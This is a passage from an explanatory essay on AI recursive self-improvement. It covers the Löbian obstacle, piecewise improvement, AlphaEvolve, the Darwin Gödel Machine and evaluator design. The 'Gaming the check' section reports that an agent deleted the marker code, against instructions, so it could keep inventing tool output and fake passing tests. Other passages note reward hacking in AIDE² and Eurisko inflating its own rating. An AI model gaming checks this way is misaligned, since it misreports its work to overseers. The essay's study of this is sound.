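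This problem arises even if the successor is no smarter, since the AI has the same trouble with its own future decisions. A Gödel machine seems to face it too. If a rewrite only speeds up the searcher, the machine can show that the new searcher will find the same proofs sooner. But if the benefit depends on later rewrites that the machine can't yet predict, it has to show that whatever its successor proves useful really will be useful.

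### Trusting a successor without predicting it

*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI* (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff, 2013) called this problem the Löbian obstacle. The paper studied agents that "tile", meaning that each agent approves a successor with the same goals and much the same way of making decisions.

They wanted proof because small risks add up. If each self-modification has an independent 0.1% chance of corrupting the AI's goals, the chance of at least one corruption over 1,000 modifications is about 63%. Tests can make the risk per change small, but the total still grows with each change. A proof adds no new risk with each change if its axioms are true. Computer chips are predictable enough for such axioms to be plausible. Yudkowsky thought that something like proof might suit particular kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, especially changes that could affect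 the AI's goals.

A commenter on the draft objected that one could just as well model a self-improving AI as the Chinese economy, or as a chess program that tunes its own weights. Yudkowsky accepted that the model was very far from realistic AI, but argued that anyone who can't solve the simple version is unlikely to solve the real one. He drew an analogy to chess, where knowing how to play perfectly with infinite computing power isn't enough to build a good program, but someone who doesn't know even that is confused about the game.

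In *Vingean Reflection*, a 2015 report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Fallenstein and Soares studied the broader question of how an agent can trust a successor whose actions it can't predict. If the agent could predict them in detail, it would already be as smart as the successor, so it has to reason about the successor abstractly. They considered formal proof the best available model of such reasoning, though they thought real agents were unlikely to rely on it entirely.

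People already trust machines in this way. Yudkowsky (2016), in a wiki entry also called *Vingean reflection*, gives the example of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue. Its programmers couldn't predict its moves against Garry Kasparov, but they knew how it searched through possible positions, so they had good reason to believe that its moves were aimed at winning. This is encouraging for self-improvement, but Deep Blue's programmers had written the search themselves. The weights of a language model contain no comparable procedure that an engineer, or the model, can simply read.

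An agent that trusts its successor without good reason can run into the procrastination paradox, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) discusses alongside the Löbian obstacle. Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each day it trusts that it will press the button tomorrow, so it doesn't press it today. It never presses the button, even though its reasoning may contain no contradiction.

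### What the partial solutions give up

One way around Löb's theorem is to give each successor weaker axioms. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) explains, in a summary of the tiling work, that an agent can prove its successor's axioms are consistent only if they are weaker than its own. Suppose the first agent uses T plus ten extra layers of axioms, each stating that everything below it is consistent. It can approve a successor with nine layers, which can approve one with eight, and so on until the layers run out. Later agents may be faster, but each can prove less than the one before.

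Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also found two ways to construct an endless chain of agents. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), each agent can justify activating the next, and none falls below a fixed level of deductive power. The constructions show that the obstacle isn't absolute, but they leave out much of what a real agent needs. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called their extension to probabilities very crude, and they had no good decision rule for agents with limited computing power. The results still covered only limited kinds of agent by 2019, according to *Embedded Agency*, such as those that aim for a "good enough" outcome rather than the best one.

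*Paradoxes of rational agency* suggests a simpler option of letting the successor think but not act. The successor finds theorems, and the original agent decides what to do with them. For a system that edits itself, this could mean not allowing it to change some of its code. The protected code would then never improve, which may matter little if it is small and works well, but would limit progress if it became the slowest part of the system.

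Other approaches change the kind of reasoning the system uses. Löb's theorem follows from three standard rules about belief and the existence of self-referential sentences, so a logic that avoids the obstacle has to drop or weaken at least one of these. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) offers two such logics. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with noticing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch tiling results for agents that maximize expected utility. This is probably the most realistic approach, since no real agent is certain about the world. But if an agent is only 99.9% sure that each change is safe, the risk still accumulates over many changes, which is what proof was meant to prevent.

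### Proof, tests and the speed of a takeoff

An AI that insisted on proving every change worthwhile before making it might improve slowly or never start. This would favor a slow takeoff, but only if AIs were much more cautious than the people who build them. Löb's theorem limits what an AI can guarantee about a successor, but doesn't stop it from building one. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* pointed out in 2014 that AI's recent successes had come from a shift away from logic and toward statistical learning, which is even more obvious now.

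An AI could also require proof for only some changes. It might prove that a faster piece of code gives the same output as the old one, test a new training method, and prove that neither interferes with the part of the system that holds its goals. This would allow much faster progress than proving everything. This approach suits the seed AI of 2001 better than a language model, whose goals, as far as it has any, are spread through its weights, so it's hard even to state what the AI should prove.

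An AI that accepts test results avoids Löb's obstacle. The Darwin Gödel Machine does this by replacing Schmidhuber's proofs with tests. But the AI loses any guarantee about behavior outside the tests, and Moser and colleagues show how badly this can go even when no one is trying to cheat. In a ten-task version of their construction, a program can solve all ten tasks but takes too long on each, so it scores zero on a test with a time limit. Each update makes the program fast on one task but unable to do another, and each passes the test. After five updates, the program scores five but can solve only five of the tasks. Moser and colleagues recommend an occasional test with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. A fast takeoff might leave little time for such checks, but it wouldn't necessarily stop without them.

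### Whether an AI would want a successor it doesn't understand

Even an AI that could build a successor without proving it safe might decide not to. Suppose the AI has goals for the future. A more capable successor would shape that future according to its own goals, and an AI that doesn't understand its successor can't be sure those goals match its own. People face the same problem with the AI. A Gödel machine has a safeguard built in, since it changes its goal only if it can prove that the change is better according to the old goal.

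The strength of this reason depends on what the AI expects to happen if it doesn't build a successor. Suppose it expects to achieve 60% of what it wants without a successor, all of it with a successor that shares its goals, and none of it with one that doesn't. It should then build the successor only if it is more than 60% sure that their goals match. A highly capable AI that expected to achieve most of what it wants without a successor might need to be very confident, and gaining that confidence could take longer than designing the successor. This would slow a takeoff even if self-improvement were technically easy.

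Competition weakens the argument. If a rival is about to build a successor, the AI's chance of success without one might fall from 60% to 10%, and then a gamble with a 20% chance looks worthwhile. If only some AIs hold back, the others will produce the next generation. The AIs might all agree to hold back, but each would need a way to check that the others were complying. As long as developers control the computers, an AI's reluctance matters only if the AI can act on it. A company that wants a better model can use a more willing AI or have people do the work.

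An AI that only wants to finish its current task, or to earn reward before some deadline, also has little reason to care what a successor does afterward. It might improve a training program the same way it would fix any other code. The argument requires the AI to have goals that extend well beyond the task and to notice that a successor could threaten them.

Finally, some goals are easy to pass on. If an AI's goal is to increase a number in an account, or to carry out the instructions in a file, it can give its successor the same goal in a sentence. The successor could still interpret the sentence differently, but that is a smaller risk than losing a complicated set of values that nobody has written down. An AI can also become more capable without retraining, by running on faster chips or by improving its scaffold. These changes are much less likely to alter its goals because they don't change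 its weights. An AI that avoided training a successor might therefore still improve itself considerably. It would have the most reason to hesitate over changes to its training code.

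## Improving one component at a time

In the 2010 LessWrong thread, someone answered the capacity argument by pointing out that an AI doesn't need room for a model of its whole design. It can work out how one small part functions, improve that part, and move on to the next. If the AI is a computer program, it can also make itself think faster by building faster processors, which doesn't require it to understand how it thinks.

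Improving one component at a time is a good answer to the capacity argument. An AI that could hold only 1% of its design in mind could still work through the design in a hundred pieces. But another participant replied that whether this works depends on how much the parts of a mind rely on one another and how far those interactions reach. On this view, much of what makes people capable is a stock of ideas that encourage or suppress each other, so losing one idea may disable others that depend on it. A change that improved one part of such a mind could easily damage the rest.

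### The 2008 exchange about swapping parts

Commenters had argued about the same problem in 2008, under Yudkowsky's post on recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky had imagined an AI that tries to write a better algorithm for storing and retrieving its memories. One commenter objected that nobody can replace pieces of a running program and expect it to work, unless the program is trivial or extremely modular. The commenter thought modular programs were inefficient, so the first AIs would probably be more like the brain, a mass of interconnected systems. If such an AI operated on itself, the commenter argued, it would produce far more broken AIs than working ones. The commenter concluded only that self-improvement would be slow, not that it was impossible.

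Others answered with examples of software that engineers upgrade while it runs. Early Lisp systems allowed this decades ago, and telephone switches and network routers depend on it. A switch that must work 99.9999% of the time can be down for only about 32 seconds a year. An AI could also restart after a change. On efficiency, one commenter noted that a compiler can turn a tidy modular program into a fast but tangled one, so an AI could edit the tidy version and run the tangled one.

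These replies show that parts can be replaceable, but engineers can replace a part in a telephone switch because they know exactly what it has to do. It's less clear what a part of a mind has to do. A professional programmer in the same discussion asked what "better" would mean for a memory algorithm that gave better answers but took longer. Yudkowsky replied that a reasonably sophisticated AI would know why remembering things was useful and which other kinds of thinking relied on it, so it could weigh better answers against the extra time. He conceded that an AI without this insight would find it harder to rewrite itself, and that human programmers would probably do most of the work of improving it. A badly written AI might be the mess that the first commenter described, in which case it would probably "stay inert".

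The concession matters more now, because nobody can say what most of a language model's weights are for. But engineers designed the training code and the chips in parts, and they know what each part is supposed to do. So whether an AI can improve itself piece by piece depends partly on which pieces it works on and how strongly each is coupled to the others.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Herbert Simon's *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) describes a class of systems that can be worked on one part at a time. In a "nearly decomposable" system, the interactions between subsystems are weak compared with those inside each subsystem, but not negligible. Each subsystem behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and in the long run only their combined behavior affects it.

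Simon's example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose the cubicles all start at different temperatures. After several hours, each room will be at nearly the same temperature throughout, but the rooms will still differ. After several days, the whole building will be at one temperature. Once the rooms have settled, one thermometer per room is enough to follow what happens next, so someone working on one room can ignore the cubicles in the others.

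He also argued that complex systems tend to have this structure because it makes them much quicker to assemble. He imagined two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches each have 1,000 parts. When the phone rings, Tempus has to put down his unfinished watch, and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, then joins those in tens, so an interruption destroys only a little of his work. If there is a 1% chance of interruption each time a part is added, Simon estimated that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long per watch. The figure is closer to 2,000 if we include the time Hora spends on the assemblies he completes. An AI that improves itself through small changes, each of which leaves a working system, has the same advantage as Hora, because a mistake loses only the latest change.

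It's doubtful that the argument applies inside a trained network. Evolution and watchmakers build systems from parts that have to hold together at each stage, but training adjusts all of a network's weights at once, so stable subassemblies matter less. Simon noted that nearly decomposable systems are a tiny fraction of all conceivable ones. If some important systems lack this structure, he wrote, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding".

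### Ten parts with two settings each

The biologist Stuart Kauffman developed a model that shows how coupling between parts affects improving a design one part at a time. Kauffman and Weinberger (1989), in *The NK Model of Rugged Fitness Landscapes*, used it to study how antibodies evolve, but it applies to any design with many parts. A design has N parts, each with two possible settings. Each part's contribution depends on its own setting and the settings of K other parts. For every combination of those settings, the contribution is a random number between 0 and 1. The design's score is the average of its parts' contributions.

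An improver who knows nothing about the interactions starts with random settings, changes one part at a time, and keeps each change that raises the score. The process stops when no single change helps. The design is then at a local peak, which may not be the best possible design.

Suppose there are ten parts, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible designs. If the parts don't interact (K = 0), each has one setting that is better whatever the others are doing. There is only one peak, and the improver always reaches it, after five changes on average. If every part affects every other (K = 9), changing one part gives the whole design a new random score. A design is a local peak if it beats the ten designs that differ from it by one part, and the chance of this is 1 in 11. The expected number of local peaks is therefore

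2¹⁰ / 11 ≈ 93.

Only one of these is the best design, and the improver usually gets stuck on another after about three changes.

Larger designs show what happens in between. Kauffman and Weinberger simulated 100 attempts at each level of interaction. With 96 parts, the averages were:

| Other parts affecting each part | Changes before getting stuck | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.8 | 0.66 |
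| 2 | 45.2 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 27.7 | 0.68 |
| 48 | 8.9 | 0.61 |
| 95 | 5.1 | 0.58 |

Piecewise improvement achieves very little when every part interacts with every other, since a random design scores 0.5 on average. A small amount of interaction slightly raises the final score. The size of the design matters much less than the coupling. When each part interacts with only a few others, the improver does about as well with 96 parts as with 8. The complexity of a mind is therefore a weak objection to piecewise improvement unless its parts are also tightly coupled.

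An improver can escape some local peaks by changing several parts together. In the ten-part design with full interaction, allowing changes to up to two parts at once cuts the expected number of peaks from 93 to about 18. But the number of possible changes at each step rises from 10 to 55, and grows very quickly as more parts change together. An improver who understands which parts interact can try the promising combinations first. The model's interactions are random, so it probably exaggerates how hard it is to escape local peaks in a design that somebody planned.

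### Amdahl's law

Even if the parts don't interfere with each other, improving one of them may not help the whole very much. Programmers know this as Amdahl's law, after the computer designer Gene Amdahl. If a part takes up a fraction *p* of the total time, and someone makes that part *s* times as fast, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes, and one part of it takes 20. Making that part twice as fast cuts the job to 90 minutes, a speedup of 1.11. Making it infinitely fast still leaves 80 minutes, a speedup of only 1.25.

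Amdahl's law limits how much faster a system can become when only one part of it is sped up. An improver can then turn to whichever part now takes the most time, and if every part becomes twice as fast, so does the whole. The lasting limit comes from the parts that nobody can speed up. If those take up 10% of the original running time, the whole can never become more than ten times as fast. The law also applies only to speed. A better learning method could make a model more capable without making anything faster, and the law doesn't limit that gain.

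### AlphaEvolve

The best-documented example of an AI improving components of its own development is AlphaEvolve, which Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, built at Google DeepMind. It uses Google's Gemini language models to improve computer programs. An engineer supplies a working program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes an evaluator that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats these steps:

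1. It picks an earlier program from its database, along with a few others for inspiration, and puts them into a prompt with their scores.
2. A Gemini model suggests edits to the program.
3. The evaluator runs the edited program and scores it.
4. Promising programs go into the database for later rounds.

Since the database holds many programs, a search that gets stuck on one can continue from another.

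Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve on a kernel, a small program that performs one heavily used operation on a chip. This kernel multiplies the large matrices (tables of numbers) that Gemini's training relies on. To run efficiently, it has to divide each multiplication into blocks of the right size for the chip, and AlphaEvolve searched for a better rule for choosing the blocks. A bad rule could waste time but could not produce wrong answers, because the rule affects only how the kernel divides the work. The researchers used half of the matrix sizes that users needed for the search and tested the resulting rule on the other half.

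The new rule made the kernel 23% faster on average than the rule experts had designed, and cut Gemini's overall training time by 1%. The kernel must therefore have taken up only about 4 or 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast kernel would have made training only about 5% faster.

Gemini helped to speed up its own training, which is an example of the piecewise argument in practice. This took some knowledge of matrices and chips but no understanding of why Gemini behaves as it does. Novikov and colleagues report that a task that used to take engineers several months took days, though Google DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaEvolve* (2025), puts the earlier effort at weeks.

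AlphaEvolve also found a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovers, on average, 0.7% of the computing power in all of Google's data centers. Engineers preferred the rule to a neural network partly because it is a short formula they can read. AlphaEvolve sped up FlashAttention, a kernel for another central operation in language models, by 32% in one configuration, and human experts confirmed that the result was correct for all inputs. It also removed some unnecessary bits from an arithmetic circuit in the design of Google's own AI chips, known as TPUs. This result was less impressive because the software that engineers use later in the design process found the same saving independently.

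AlphaEvolve can change several parts of a program at once. Its best-known mathematical result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than Volker Strassen's 1969 method requires. To find it, AlphaEvolve edited a search program over 15 rounds, changing how the program started, learned and measured error. These parts interact, so improving each separately might well have failed.

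### Kernels and chips in 2026

A year later, AlphaEvolve had become a regular tool for designing Google's next TPUs, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026). In two days, it found better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, a task that had previously taken people months. The payments company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models and improve the model's quality. That speedup is far more than Gemini's 1%, perhaps because Google's engineers had already heavily optimized Gemini's training. Anyone can now build a similar system, since *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source one that matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmark problems.

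Kernel engineers have also started to ask whether AI agents still need the layers of software that people built to make the problem manageable. Barber (2026), in *Make this forward pass as fast as possible*, discusses an argument from the developers of TVM, a compiler for machine learning, for keeping a small, stable compiler between the agents and the hardware. They argue that optimizing a kernel is a search that costs money at every step and can get stuck at a local peak, and that shared tools would save agents from rebuilding the same machinery each time. If they are right, modular design is useful to AIs for much the same reason it is useful to people.

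An AI can also redesign several coupled parts together. 华尔街见闻's *一颗完全由AI设计的芯片，全球首款！*, a Chinese news report, describes Redwood, an AI chip for robots and drones from the startup Architect Labs. Two human architects wrote the specification. The company's AI system then designed the circuits, tested them, and wrote the chip's basic software and kernels, all in under two weeks. It optimized these together, whereas chip companies usually work on them in sequence. So far the design runs on a reprogrammable chip. From measurements there, the company projects that a manufactured version would do 1.75 times as much work as a comparable Nvidia product while using a little over half the power. A language model running on Redwood has found ways to speed up Redwood.

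doubleAI's *Can LLMs redesign themselves as they train?* (2026) describes an attempt to apply component understanding to the network itself, rather than the machinery around it. An AI agent reads a network's internal state during training and diagnoses what the network is failing to learn. It then changes the training data, the objective, the rule for updating the weights, or the architecture. The agent needs to understand one failure well enough to fix it, which is much easier than explaining the whole network. This work could matter more than faster kernels because it can change what the model can do.

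### Which parts have to improve

AlphaEvolve shows that an AI can improve its own development without fully understanding itself, but it's much weaker evidence for a fast takeoff. A 1% cut in training time is a one-time gain, and halving that time would take about 69 such cuts, each 1% of what remained. The gain does feed back a little, because Google can train a slightly better Gemini on the same budget, and Novikov and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works better with stronger models. But a 1% saving probably makes the next improvement only slightly easier to find.

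The feedback would be much stronger if the AI improved whatever limits the pace of research. With AlphaEvolve, much of what limits the pace is human work. Alexander Novikov told VentureBeat, in *Meet AlphaEvolve, the Google AI that writes its own code*, that the team tries to identify the critical pieces where a speedup would have the most impact. So people chose the component, and they also wrote the evaluator. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering hidden constraints and working out how to score solutions so that the search would produce valid ones. If writing the evaluator takes three months and the search takes three days, a faster search can save at most three days.

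Amdahl's law applies to research as well as to programs. Suppose people keep doing the 10% of research work that AIs can't do, and AIs do the rest instantly. Research then goes at most ten times as fast. Even with that limit, progress that would have taken people five years would take six months, which is fast enough to count as a hard takeoff. If people have to keep doing half of the work, research only doubles in speed, and the same progress takes two and a half years.

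Faster processors are a special case because they speed up all of an AI's thinking, including its work on better processors. An AI could therefore speed up its own research without understanding how it thinks. But someone still has to manufacture the chips. If a new chip takes one year to design and another to manufacture and test, cutting the design time to two weeks nearly halves the total. After that, even instant design would save only another two weeks.

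## Testing changes that nobody can explain

The engineers who used AlphaEvolve didn't need to know how Gemini works, but they knew what a matrix kernel is for. Trial and selection can work with even less knowledge. A system makes a change, runs the result, scores it, keeps or discards the change, and repeats. It needs an evaluator, but it can pick changes at random, and nobody has to explain why a change helped.

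The number of tests needed to improve a system without understanding it depends heavily on what the evaluator measures. Suppose a machine has 100 switches and only one correct combination. If a meter shows how many switches are in the right position, someone who knows nothing else about the machine can flip each switch in turn, undo the flips that lower the reading, and find the combination in about 100 tests. If the machine instead has only a light that comes on when every switch is right, the same person will need about 6 × 10²⁹ tests on average.

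### Evolution

The human brain shows that trial and selection can produce a mind, but it's weaker evidence that this is easy. If evolution had never produced intelligence, nobody would be around to notice, so we can't infer from its success on Earth how often it would succeed elsewhere.

Evolution also took a huge number of trials. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated at least five million years ago. At 25 years a generation, that is 200,000 generations. If each had about 10,000 breeding individuals, there were some two billion trials, each lasting much of a lifetime. Evolution also started from an animal that was already clever.

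Trial and selection can be faster in software than in biological evolution, because a test can finish in minutes and whatever proposes the changes can make educated guesses, whereas mutations are random. But an educated guess requires some understanding, so the speed of the process depends partly on how much understanding goes into the proposals.

### AM, Eurisko and the bootstrap fallacy

Long before language models, AI researchers tried to build programs that could keep improving themselves, but they kept stalling. The best known are AM and Eurisko, which Douglas Lenat wrote in the 1970s and early 1980s. AM started with elementary ideas about sets and a few hundred rules of thumb. It altered and combined its concepts, looked for examples, and pursued what its rules rated as interesting, which led it to multiplication and prime numbers. Eurisko could also alter its rules of thumb, so in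 principle it could get better at discovery. With Lenat's help, it designed fleets that won a national war-game tournament two years in a row.

Hall (2007) writes in *Self-improving AI* that these programs came closest to the kind of learning that researchers wanted, but both eventually stopped making progress. Lenat's explanation was that AM had benefited from the programming language Lisp. Its concepts were short pieces of Lisp code, and a small change to one that defines a mathematical idea often produces another mathematical idea. Small changes to longer code, such as the rules of thumb, mostly produced nonsense.

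The search also gets harder as the program finds more concepts. With 100 concepts, it has 4,950 pairs to try combining, and with 1,000 it has 499,500. Unless the program gets better at telling which pairs are promising, it will spend more and more of its time on useless ones.

Failures like these led people in AI and cognitive science to call the idea of a machine that can improve itself without limit the "bootstrap fallacy". Hall accepts that many programs have hit a ceiling, but asks whether every possible program must. One general argument for a ceiling is that a learner needs assumptions about where to look for solutions. Strong assumptions help it learn quickly on familiar kinds of problems but make it miss solutions elsewhere, and without them it is too slow to be useful.

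Hall replies that evolution faces the same problem, since each thing it builds increases the number of things it could try next. By the reasoning that explains AM's failure, evolution should have stopped at single-celled life. It didn't, so there must be some way to keep the search manageable as complexity grows. Animal bodies suggest one, since a mutation that lengthens a leg doesn't also have to lengthen the muscles, nerves and blood vessels, which grow to fit.

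Language models give software a partial substitute for human hunches. A model trained on a great deal of human code can suggest changes a programmer might try in almost any kind of program, which means that far fewer of its suggestions are nonsense. This greatly weakens the argument about hunches but doesn't refute it, because the model's suggestions may still fail on problems unlike any that people have worked on.

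### The Darwin Gödel Machine

The best-known recent system of this kind is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built to improve its own scaffold. It started with a single agent, made up of the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two simple tools. One tool ran commands, and the other could view a file or overwrite it, but only as a whole. The model's weights never changed. Each round had five steps:

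1. The system chooses a parent from an archive of all the working agents so far. It favors agents that score well and have few working offspring. An agent that solves a fraction α of its test problems and has n working offspring gets the weight

   1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n).

An agent that solves 30% and has no offspring has a weight of 0.12, so it is slightly more likely to become a parent than an agent with a weight of 0.10 that solves 50% and has four offspring.
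2. Another model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a problem the parent failed to solve, then writes a request for one general improvement.
3. The parent makes the requested change to a copy of its own code, producing a new agent.
4. The system tests the new agent on ten programming problems, and on more if it does well.
5. If the new agent can still edit code, the system adds it to the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent. Otherwise the system discards it.

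Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two benchmarks. On SWE-bench, which asks an agent to fix reported problems in real software projects, the score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. A leading open-source agent designed by people scored 51.0% on the same problems. On Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%.

The changes behind these gains were ordinary, and a programmer can easily explain them afterward. Agents learned to view particular lines of a file and to replace one piece of text without rewriting the rest. They began to retry when an attempt had changed only tests, and to produce several solutions and have a model pick the best. Predicting which changes would help was harder, since a tool that suits one agent may confuse another. Two ancestors of the best agent scored worse than their own parents, so a system that accepted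 only immediate gains would have missed the best agent.

### How much the recursion added

Zhang and colleagues also ran versions of the system with one feature removed or changed. The Polyglot scores here come from the about 50 problems they used during the search, so they differ from the scores on the full benchmark.

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
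| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always edits the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| The starting agent makes every edit | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| Keeps only the newest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |

The archive mattered most. A system that kept only its newest working agent barely improved, because one bad edit made every later edit harder.

The important comparison for recursive self-improvement is between the full system and a version in which the starting agent made every edit. That version's SWE-bench score still rose by 19 points, and letting improved agents edit themselves added another 11. This is some evidence that recursion helps, but it isn't strong. The full system cost about $22,000 to run and the version with a fixed editor about $10,000, so the additional gain could come partly from the extra spending. With 200 test problems, the difference between two such scores also has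 a standard error of about five points.

An agent chosen for having the best score tends to be worse than that score suggests. The best Polyglot agent solved 38.0% of the problems used in the search but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. Some of the gain therefore came from luck or from fitting those particular problems.

The improvements also carried over unevenly to other models. When Zhang and colleagues put Claude 3.7 Sonnet into the scaffold that had evolved on SWE-bench, its score on that benchmark rose from 19.0% to 59.5%. The scaffold that had evolved with a different model on Polyglot raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score there only from 35.6% to 36.8%. Some scaffold changes probably make up for one model's weaknesses and so do little for others.

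### Gaming the check

Zhang and colleagues also tried the system on a known fault of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When the model had a lot of text to keep track of, it sometimes wrote made-up tool output instead of running the tool. It could then report that its code had passed tests it had never run. To catch this, the scaffold added special markers to the record whenever the agent used a tool. A checker then searched for those markers in the model's own text, where they could only be imitations. The best possible score was 2.

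One agent reached 1.67 honestly, and its ancestors had tried fixes such as deleting fake tool output. Another reached a perfect 2 after only two edits in its lineage. It had removed the code that added the markers, despite instructions to leave them alone, so the checker had nothing to find and the model could go on inventing results. Zhang and colleagues had even hidden the checking code from the agents. When they didn't hide it, agents gamed the checker more often.

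This can happen without any intention to cheat, because the loop keeps whatever scores well, and an edit that removed the evidence of the fault scored as well as one that removed the fault itself. Eurisko had a similar problem decades earlier, when one of its rules earned a top rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers of other valuable rules. Anyone who read the edit that removed the markers could have seen the problem, but a loop of this kind works without anyone reading the edits.

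### Other systems that test their own changes

Researchers have built several related systems, which differ mainly in what they allow to change. None of them modifies the weights of the model that proposes the changes.

| System | What changes | What stays fixed, apart from those weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel Agent | Its own code, including the code that makes changes | The test tasks |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | The scaffold | The benchmark, and the rules for choosing parents and keeping offspring |
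| Huxley-Gödel Machine | The scaffold | The benchmark and the method of choosing parents |
| Red Queen Gödel Machine | The agent's code and, from stage to stage, the evaluator | The evaluator within a stage |
| Autoresearch | The training code of a small model | The agent, the score and the time per experiment |
| AIDE² | The code of a research agent | The tasks, the hidden scores and the computing budget per test |

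The Gödel Agent (2024), which preceded the Darwin Gödel Machine, was in one way more ambitious. It edited its own code while running, and *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that it could also edit the procedure that made the edits. Zhang and colleagues point out that getting better at the tasks used to score such systems doesn't always make them better at changing themselves. Their system mostly avoids this problem because it is scored on programming tasks, and editing a scaffold is also programming.

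The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead chooses parents by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descent will be, because an agent can score well and still have descendants that perform poorly. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) explains that the name refers to the biologist Huxley's idea of a clade, an ancestor together with all its descendants.

The Red Queen Gödel Machine addresses the problem that gains tend to level off. According to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026), improvement slows or stalls once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can distinguish. Similarly, if every candidate gets full marks on an exam, the results can't be used to pick the best one. The system therefore improves its evaluators along with its agents. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, who proposed the introspection threshold, say it does this in stages, which keeps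 the standard from changing constantly.

Autoresearch, which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, is much simpler. An agent edits one file containing the design and training code of a small language model. It trains the model for five minutes and keeps the edit if the model gets better at predicting text that it wasn't trained on. The agent can run about 100 of these experiments in a night. The agent itself stays the same, so its discoveries don't make it a better researcher. It may even become a worse one for a while. *Rehearse* (2026) reports that as successes pile up in such a loop, the agent commits more firmly to its judgment about what to try next, while that judgment becomes less reliable.

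The startup Weco designed AIDE² to improve the agent that does the research as well. An inner agent works on AI research tasks, such as speeding up kernels, while an outer agent rewrites the inner agent's code. According to Weco's July report, as summarized in the Chinese article *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (Huxiu, 2026), AIDE² went through 100 rounds of rewriting in eight days. It rejected about 90% of the proposals and kept seven versions, each stronger than the last. On three benchmarks not used in the search, it beat an agent that Weco's engineers had tuned by hand for two years.

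Weco also tested whether the improved agent was better at improving agents. In the outer role, it made faster progress than the original but didn't reach a higher final score. Weco therefore claimed only that self-improvement had become more cost-effective than human engineering, not that the improved agent was a stronger improver. The second claim matters more for a takeoff because it is about recursion.

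AIDE² has better protection against gaming than the Darwin Gödel Machine. The agents can't see the private scores that decide which rewrites survive, and every test has the same computing budget, so a rewrite can't score better by using more computing power. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026) reports that on a separate set of tasks, the rate of reward hacking (scoring well without doing what the task was meant to measure) fell from 55% to 32%, compared with 39% for the agent that people had engineered. The drop is encouraging because nobody had asked the system to reduce cheating, but 32% is still high for an agent that is supposed to do research.

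### What the evaluator stands in for

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, describes every improvement loop as a claim that some signal can substitute for human judgment. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, the claim is that performance on benchmark problems can replace an engineer's opinion about which agent is better at programming, which is fairly plausible. In autoresearch, the claim is that the result of five minutes of training can replace a researcher's opinion about a training method. This may well hold for small models, but a method that helps for five minutes may not help a model that trains for months.

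Chen and colleagues rank these signals from most to least trustworthy, starting with formal proof checkers and ending with a model's unaided opinion of its own work. They find that systems with stronger signals have shown stronger self-improvement. Without outside feedback, models largely can't correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. Almost all the new systems in the survey that revise their own answers therefore check them against something external, such as a program's actual output.

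*MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) reports that more than two thirds of the self-improvement systems it surveyed rely on targets that a machine can check. It also compared 22 domains and found that the existence of an improvement loop depends on whether a machine can check the results, rather than on how good models are at the work. In five of the domains, models were already competent but there was no target that a machine could check.

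A language model can act as the judge and assess things that no simple test covers, such as whether an explanation is clear, but the loop can exploit any weakness in the judge. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes six rounds of attempts to improve a judge by changing its instructions. Changing what the judge looked for achieved nothing, and the only gain came from fixing the order in which it wrote its output. The paper recommends keeping model judges but giving fixed, mechanical checks a veto over them.

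If a system improves its own evaluator, something still has to decide whether the new evaluator is better than the old one. If another evaluator decides, the same question arises about that one. At some point the system needs a check it didn't invent, such as a proof checker, an experiment or a person. Chen and colleagues found that nearly all the research they surveyed improves systems against fixed, external standards, and very few systems rewrite their own definition of "better" without human review.

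Needing an outside evaluator doesn't by itself make a takeoff slow. People may have to write a test only once, and a system can then use it thousands of times. The world also provides some tests that are hard to exhaust, such as whether a model can predict text written after its training ended. The need for people would slow a takeoff much more if every few improvements required a new test. Any test is still limited to the ideas submitted to it, so Chen and colleagues treat checking results and choosing what is worth evaluating as separate problems.

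### Research questions without a score

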